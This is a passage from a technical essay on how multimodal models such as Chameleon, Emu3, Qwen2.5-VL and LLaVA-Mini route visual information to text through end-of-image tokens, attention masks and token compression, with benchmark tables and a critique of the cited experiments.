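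The *Emu3* report rules out initialization from Llama-2's weights. It describes training from scratch without a pretrained language model, and mentions Llama-2 only as an example of the architecture. The feed-forward networks also differ in width (14,336 units in Emu3 and 11,008 in Llama-2-7B), so Emu3 couldn't simply have loaded Llama-2-7B's weights.

The backbone column in Wen and colleagues' table actually gives the model they used for comparison, and they chose the closest available one where no true base model existed. (The same row describes Emu3's image generation as diffusion, although Emu3 generates images by predicting one token after another.)

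The training after pretraining is a more serious complication. BAAI refined the image-generating version with a loss only on image tokens. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned that version for only about 2,900 updates using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Such a short run could have changed the bottleneck's strength but probably didn't create it.

BAAI's other version, Emu3-Chat, comes from the same pretraining and uses the same image codes, but the first stage of its later training excluded the loss on image tokens. If predicting image codes keeps the bottleneck in place, Emu3-Chat should have a weaker one. Serra and colleagues mention this version but report no knockout experiments for it.

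### Which image tokens can read each other

The attention mask may be a fourth factor. Chameleon's causal mask lets only the last image token and later positions attend to the whole image, whereas a separate vision encoder like LLaVA's mixes information across patches before the image tokens reach the language model.

The causal mask is hard to separate from the way a model generates images. A model that generates images one code at a time needs the mask, because predicting the next code would be trivial if a position could read it. Transfusion, another design for models that generate both text and images, avoids this constraint. It predicts text one token at a time but generates images by diffusion, refining the whole image from noise in steps. In its original form, it lets the patches of an image attend to each other in both directions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong et al., 2026) trained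 models of this type from scratch, as did *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* for most of its experiments. Testing such a model would show whether a bottleneck can form when every image position can read the whole image.

Google's Gemma 3 has two-way attention among image tokens inside its language model. 坂上 (Sakajo), Qu and colleagues (2026), in *大規模視覚言語モデルにおける視覚情報の伝播経路と Registering の考察*, a Japanese conference paper on the paths of visual information, compared it with Qwen2.5-VL, which has a causal mask there. They blocked the text from reading either the image tokens or the end-of-image token at every layer, and measured accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench:

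| Model | No block | Image tokens blocked | End-of-image token blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.6% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.8% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.2% | 17.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.0% | 8.6% | 0.1% |

Every model here appears to depend on its end-of-image token, and the 7B Qwen model appears to depend on it completely. Sakajo and colleagues conclude that visual information probably reaches the text through both the image tokens and the end-of-image token. This would contradict a simple division in which models built on pretrained language models use only distributed transfer.

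But the paper's inspection of the outputs points to another cause. With the end-of-image token blocked, Qwen2.5-VL 7B mostly stopped following the instruction to answer with a letter. Gemma 3 4B ended its output immediately on almost every question, whichever tokens were blocked. An accuracy of 0.1% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The block evidently disrupted the models' ability to answer at all, so the scores don't measure how much visual information the end-of-image token carries. Swapping that token between two pictures would be a better test, because the model could still attend to the token.

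Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL differ in their encoders, training data and language models as well as their masks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the mask's effect. The mask might help explain why text tokens in Gemma 3 12B concentrated their attention on at most 20% of the image tokens, compared with about half in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. If every image token can attend to all the others, a few may carry enough information. But attention sinks could produce the same concentration, and only training the same model once with each mask would show what the mask does.

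Shanbhag and colleagues found that PaliGemma's image tokens pay some attention to the text, while those in Qwen2-VL-2B pay exactly none. They attribute the zero to a bias in how Qwen integrates the two kinds of input, but a causal mask makes it unavoidable whenever the image comes before the text. PaliGemma has no such mask between the image and the prompt, so its image tokens can adapt to the question. Any of them could therefore hold a summary specific to that question, which Chameleon's end-of-image token cannot do when the image comes first.

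### Different meanings of "native"

Researchers define "native" differently, so the label alone can't be used to predict which models have a bottleneck. Serra and colleagues use it for models that output both images and text, are trained from scratch and have no text-aligned encoder. Wen and colleagues count 21 "native unified" models, which can understand and generate images without calling an external tool. Most of these build on a pretrained language model, which in some cases is kept frozen. Janus-Pro is native by this definition, although Serra and colleagues class its predecessor Janus as non-native. Tong and colleagues use the word for models that generate images by diffusion, a type that Serra and colleagues didn't test.

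Some newer models are also harder to classify. *Emu3.5* describes a model with 34.1 billion parameters whose image tokenizer learned to reproduce SigLIP features as well as the image itself, so its codes should carry more meaning than Emu3's. Its transformer has the same main dimensions as Qwen3-32B, with 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and feed-forward networks 25,600 units wide. This match doesn't show that Emu3.5 started from Qwen3's weights, but it leaves that possible, whereas Emu3's dimensions rule it out for Emu3. If Emu3.5 did start from those weights, it wouldn't be native in Serra and colleagues' sense.

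None of the blocking or swapping experiments discussed so far included Emu3.5 or NEO-unify, another recent model that its developers call native. Testing Emu3.5 would be especially informative because it still predicts image codes one at a time. If it depends much less on its end-of-image token than Emu3 does, that would point to the codes or the starting weights as the cause, while an equally strong dependence would favor next-code prediction.

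## Training a bottleneck away and building one in

Researchers can change how visual information reaches text by changing which positions text tokens can attend to during training. Serra and colleagues did this to make Chameleon-7B and Emu3 less dependent on the end-of-image token. Other teams instead trained LLaVA-style models to pass an image through one or a few tokens, mainly to save computation.

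### Fine-tuning without the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the two models with LoRA on 15,000 examples, half visual instructions and half VQAv2 questions, while stopping the text from attending to the end-of-image token. They used each example once, in batches of 128, so the run took only about 117 updates. In a comparison run, the text could attend to the token as usual.

During both runs, the team tested performance on MS-COCO captions and VQAv2 questions, with the token readable and with it blocked. At first, blocking it lowered the scores a lot, especially for captions. In the masked run, the blocked scores then rose close to the normal scores, which hardly changed. In the comparison run, the gap remained. The paper plots these results as curves without final values, and its text doesn't specify which of the two models they come from, so the size of any remaining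 gap is uncertain.

The dependence on one token is therefore learned, and a little further training can change it. About a hundred small updates are unlikely to teach a model to recognize objects from scratch, so other positions probably held most of the necessary content already, or could easily be made to hold it. The image codes stayed the same, so low-level codes evidently don't force text to get its visual information through a single token, and neither does training from scratch. Either could still explain why the original training produced the dependence.

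The captions are better evidence of a new route than the VQAv2 answers, because the 7,500 training questions could also have taught the models which answers are common.

Serra and colleagues describe the result as more distributed communication, but the curves don't show how many positions are involved. The bottleneck may have moved to an adjacent position, either the last image token or the first text token. Repeating the knockouts on the fine-tuned model, starting with the last image token, would test this.

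The fine-tuned model may also still use the end-of-image token when it isn't blocked. Blocking the token shows only that the model can work without it, as with the fallback routes in Qwen3-VL. Serra and colleagues propose masking to make models harder to manipulate through one token, but that weakness would remain if swapping the token after fine-tuning still changed "hippopotamus" to "jaguar".

### Masks and deletions that force a summary

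VoCo-LLaMA, a LLaVA-style model from 2024, uses the opposite mask. It has a special token between the image and the text. During training, the text can attend to that token but not to the image tokens, which is the six-edge cut from the six-token example. The model can then use the picture to predict the answer only if the special token holds useful information, so training turns that token into a summary of the image.

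In *Efficient Vision-Language Models by Summarizing Visual Tokens into Compact Registers*, Yuxin Wen and colleagues (2024; not the Wen team behind *UniG2U-Bench*) forced the model to summarize the image in a few learned tokens, called registers, placed after the image tokens. The first few layers of the language model process everything, and then the image tokens are removed. After that, the text can get visual information only from the registers, apart from what it absorbed in those first layers.

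VoCo-LLaMA scores 72.3% on VQAv2 and 57.0% on GQA with its single token, compared with 78.5% and 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model and 576 image tokens. So a model can be trained to use a bottleneck even if it has a pretrained language model and a text-aligned encoder, the two features associated with distributed transfer in the comparison of seven models.

### How LLaVA-Mini gets down to one vision token

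In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid that loss of accuracy. They first examined which layers of LLaVA-1.5 need the image tokens. Removing the tokens in layers 1 to 4 destroyed performance on GQA and MMBench, while removing them in the later layers did little harm. The team concluded that the text takes up visual information in the early layers, so they moved this step before the language model.

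That interpretation of the early layers is open to doubt. Kaduri and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B can describe pictures well when its text tokens attend to the image tokens only in layers 4 to 20. Removing the image tokens from a layer is harsher than blocking the text tokens from attending to them, because the image tokens also miss that layer's processing. The collapse may come from this missed processing rather than from lost transfer to the text.

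LLaVA-Mini starts from the same 576 image vectors as LLaVA-1.5 and sends them to two new modules.

The compression module has one learned query vector, q, which it compares with all 576 image vectors, H:

vision token = softmax((q + PE(q)) · (H + PE(H))ᵀ) · H

PE encodes position in the picture. The vision token is an average of the image vectors, weighted by the softmax. With three vectors and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it would consist mostly of the middle one. The weights depend on the picture but not on the question. The position codes affect only the weights, so any information about where things are has to come from CLIP's own vectors.

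The pre-fusion module has four transformer layers of the same design as the language model's. It takes in all 576 image vectors and the user's instruction tokens, and passes on only the vectors at the instruction's positions. Each of those positions can attend to the whole image and take in the visual information relevant to the instruction. The language model then receives the single vision token and these fused text tokens.

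LLaVA-Mini averages 57.9 on 11 image benchmarks, compared with 56.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and uses 77% less computation. Its higher average comes from large gains on a few benchmarks. It scores slightly lower than LLaVA-1.5 on six of the 11, including VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA.

### Whether one token really carries the picture

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with more vision tokens, with a plain average in place of the learned compression, and without pre-fusion. The table gives accuracy in percent.

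| Model | Vision tokens | VQAv2 | GQA | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 1 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 64 | 78.5 | 61.6 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini, plain average | 1 | 76.1 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-Mini, no pre-fusion | 1 | 72.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-Mini, no pre-fusion | 64 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-Mini, no pre-fusion | 144 | 76.9 | 58.9 | 64.9 |
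| VoCo-LLaMA | 1 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 58.8 |

Without pre-fusion, the single token does about as well as VoCo-LLaMA's on VQAv2 and worse on GQA. Adding pre-fusion raises the scores on VQAv2, GQA and MMBench by 5 to 8 points, more than the model gains from having 144 vision tokens. The fused text tokens must therefore carry much of the visual information.

The vision token also seems to matter less with pre-fusion. Going from one vision token to 64 adds 2.9 points on VQAv2 without pre-fusion but only 0.9 with it. Even using a plain average of the 576 vectors, which blurs the whole picture together, lowers the full model's scores by only 1 to 2 points. Removing the vision token while keeping pre-fusion would be the decisive test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. I would expect a small loss on short questions, but I can't confirm that from the table.

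LLaVA-1.5 is also a lenient baseline, because pre-fusion adds four layers of its own. With pre-fusion and all 576 vision tokens, the model scores 80.0% on VQAv2, 62.9% on GQA and 66.2% on MMBench. Measured against that version, compressing to one token costs 2.4, 2.0 and 0.6 points. (The first two scores are identical to those of a higher-resolution version in another table, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.)

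LLaVA-Mini is thus closer to a built-in text-mediated route than to Chameleon's bottleneck. With a twelve-token question, the language model receives thirteen vectors with visual content, twelve of which depend on the question. The saving is also limited in conversations, because each new question needs its own pre-fusion and the system has to keep the 576 image vectors or compute them again.

### What different summaries can hold

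| Summary | Where it forms | Can depend on a question after the image | Can the text also read the image tokens? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon's end-of-image token | inside the transformer, over many layers | no | yes |
| VoCo-LLaMA's special token | inside the language model | no | no |
| Registers | first few layers of the language model | no | only in those layers |
| LLaVA-Mini's vision token | before the language model | no | only during pre-fusion |
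| LLaVA-Mini's fused text tokens | before the language model | yes | only during pre-fusion |

VoCo-LLaMA's training required a single token to hold all the image information the text would use, whereas Chameleon's text could always read the image tokens as well as the end-of-image token. This may be why VoCo-LLaMA keeps 92% of LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score with one token, while Chameleon-7B keeps 78% of its own score when its text is blocked from reading the image tokens. The comparison is rough, because Chameleon was not trained to adapt to the block and guessing inflates both percentages.

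The accuracy lost by summarizing an image in a few tokens depends heavily on the task. MQT-LLaVA can represent an image with different numbers of tokens. Reducing them from 256 to 2 lowers its accuracy from 67.6% to 65.0% on ScienceQA, where the text of a question often contains strong clues to the answer. Accuracy falls more on GQA, from 61.6% to 50.8%, and on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, from 84.4% to 74.5%.

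Models are worse at reading text in pictures when each picture is compressed into very few tokens, but the loss is much smaller if the question tokens can attend to the picture before it is compressed. LLaMA-VID, which uses two tokens per picture, scores 49.0% on TextVQA. LLaVA-Mini, which lets the question tokens attend first, scores 57.0%, close to LLaVA-1.5's 58.2%. A version of LLaVA-Mini with four times as many pixels and 64 vision tokens reaches 59.1%.

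The clearest numbers on counting come from video. LLaVA-Mini represents each frame with one vision token and averages the fused text tokens over all frames. On MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, it correctly answers 76.0% of questions about a video's topic, 24 points more than the next-best of seven models. On counting actions it scores 18.4%, the lowest of the seven. Averaging over thousands of frames can preserve a video's topic but lose how often something happened. However, LLaVA-Mini had trained only on videos of under a minute, and it was the best of the models compared on the counting questions in MVBench, a benchmark of shorter clips.

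The evidence on localization is more limited. None of LLaVA-Mini's 11 image benchmarks requires the model to give an object's coordinates, which would be hard to do from a token made by averaging over the picture.

### Fewer image tokens in models that also generate images

Three papers from 2026 use fewer image tokens, or process them less, in models that their developers call unified or native. These models are closer to Chameleon than LLaVA is, but none of the main experiments includes Chameleon or Emu3.

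*UniCompress* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shortens the image sequence of six unified models, including VILA-U. It averages each 2 × 2 block of image tokens, which turns 256 tokens into 64, and adds four global tokens. Learned queries produce these global tokens by attending to the whole picture, much as LLaVA-Mini's compression module does. When the model generates a picture, it outputs the short sequence, and a separate decompressor expands it to full length.

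All six models lost accuracy on GQA, from 1.0 point in BAGEL to 4.1 points in UniFork. VILA-U fell from 53.4% to 51.9%. Two of the six lost more than 3 points, the maximum loss on understanding stated in the paper's introduction. Image quality also declined in all six, slightly in UniTok and severely in OpenUni.

Stronger compression harms image generation much more than question answering. When Wang and colleagues kept only a sixteenth of UniTok's local tokens, GQA accuracy fell from 55.7% to 49.0%, while a CLIP-based score of how well generated pictures match their prompts fell from 30.5 to about 11. Sixteen local tokens and four global ones are evidently enough to answer many questions about a picture, but too few to generate one that matches its prompt well.

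In *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) worked with a smaller version of VILA-U. For understanding tasks, they stopped updating the image tokens inside the language model but let the text tokens attend to the original image tokens at every layer. This cut computation by 76% and lowered GQA accuracy from 52.9% to 49.9%. Transfer stays distributed because the text can still draw on every image token.

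For generation, each image token has to help predict the next one, so the team could skip image processing only in some middle layers. Combining the two methods in joint training reduced understanding, with GQA accuracy falling from 56.0% under ordinary joint training to 33.0% when the tasks shared all parameters and 47.1% when they had separate image parameters. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of the benefit that the tasks normally give each other. By their figures, though, only understanding suffered, since image quality was better than with ordinary joint training in both cases.

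*PACE* (2026), from ByteDance and two Chinese research institutions, uses "native" for models without a separate vision encoder. Its main model has 2 billion parameters, and most of its layers come from the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, so it isn't native in Serra and colleagues' sense. The method deletes image tokens at three depths after the first four layers, keeping those that score highest for relevance to the text.

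| Model | Vision encoder | MMBench, all tokens → 25% | MathVista, all tokens → 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACE's own 2B model | no | 69.7 → 70.7 | 55.7 → 50.3 |
| SAIL-7B | no | 70.1 → 68.3 | 57.0 → 50.6 |
| OneCAT-3B | no | 83.1 → 80.0 | 60.7 → 49.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | yes | 78.4 → 69.1 | 61.3 → 34.5 |
| InternVL3 | yes | 81.1 → 76.0 | 57.0 → 41.9 |

The 25% is the share of tokens left after the last deletion. In the 2B model, three quarters of the tokens remain after the first deletion and half after the second, so computation falls by only about half. Every model's score drops on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures and diagrams.

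*PACE* attributes the contrast between the two groups to greater redundancy in models without an encoder, but Qwen3-VL's results suggest a different explanation for at least part of it. Deleting a quarter of Qwen3-VL's tokens lowers its MathVista score from 61.3 to 39.8, and deleting half or three quarters lowers it only a little further. If the loss came mainly from missing information, it should grow much more as more tokens are deleted. The method probably disturbs Qwen3-VL in some other way, perhaps because the method's developers designed it around their own model's position encoding.

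### Whether Chameleon could discard its image tokens

Serra and colleagues suggest that a model with a bottleneck could discard its image tokens once the end-of-image token has collected their content, which would save memory and computation. The 2026 results support this only indirectly. They show that models can often still understand images with fewer image tokens, but the compressed models keep dozens or hundreds of tokens spread over the picture, so the transfer is still distributed across many tokens.

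The closest direct test of discarding the image tokens is the knockout that stops the text from attending to any of them. In the current version of Serra and colleagues' paper, this knockout lowers Chameleon-7B's score from 0.48 to 0.27 on MS-COCO and from 0.34 to 0.17 on Flickr30k. Discarding the image tokens would therefore lower the score for a one-sentence caption by close to half, though it apparently wouldn't affect naming an animal. Emu3 has a weaker bottleneck but keeps 86% of its MS-COCO score under the same knockout, so it looks like the better candidate for captions.

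Most of Chameleon-7B's loss seems to involve the last image token, so a version that keeps that token and discards the other 1,023 might write captions nearly as well as the full model.

Fine-tuning could also help. Serra and colleagues trained their models with the end-of-image token masked. The reverse experiment would mask the image tokens, as in VoCo-LLaMA, and would take little compute if it needed as few updates as the original. A good test would include questions about small details of the image, asked several turns into a conversation.
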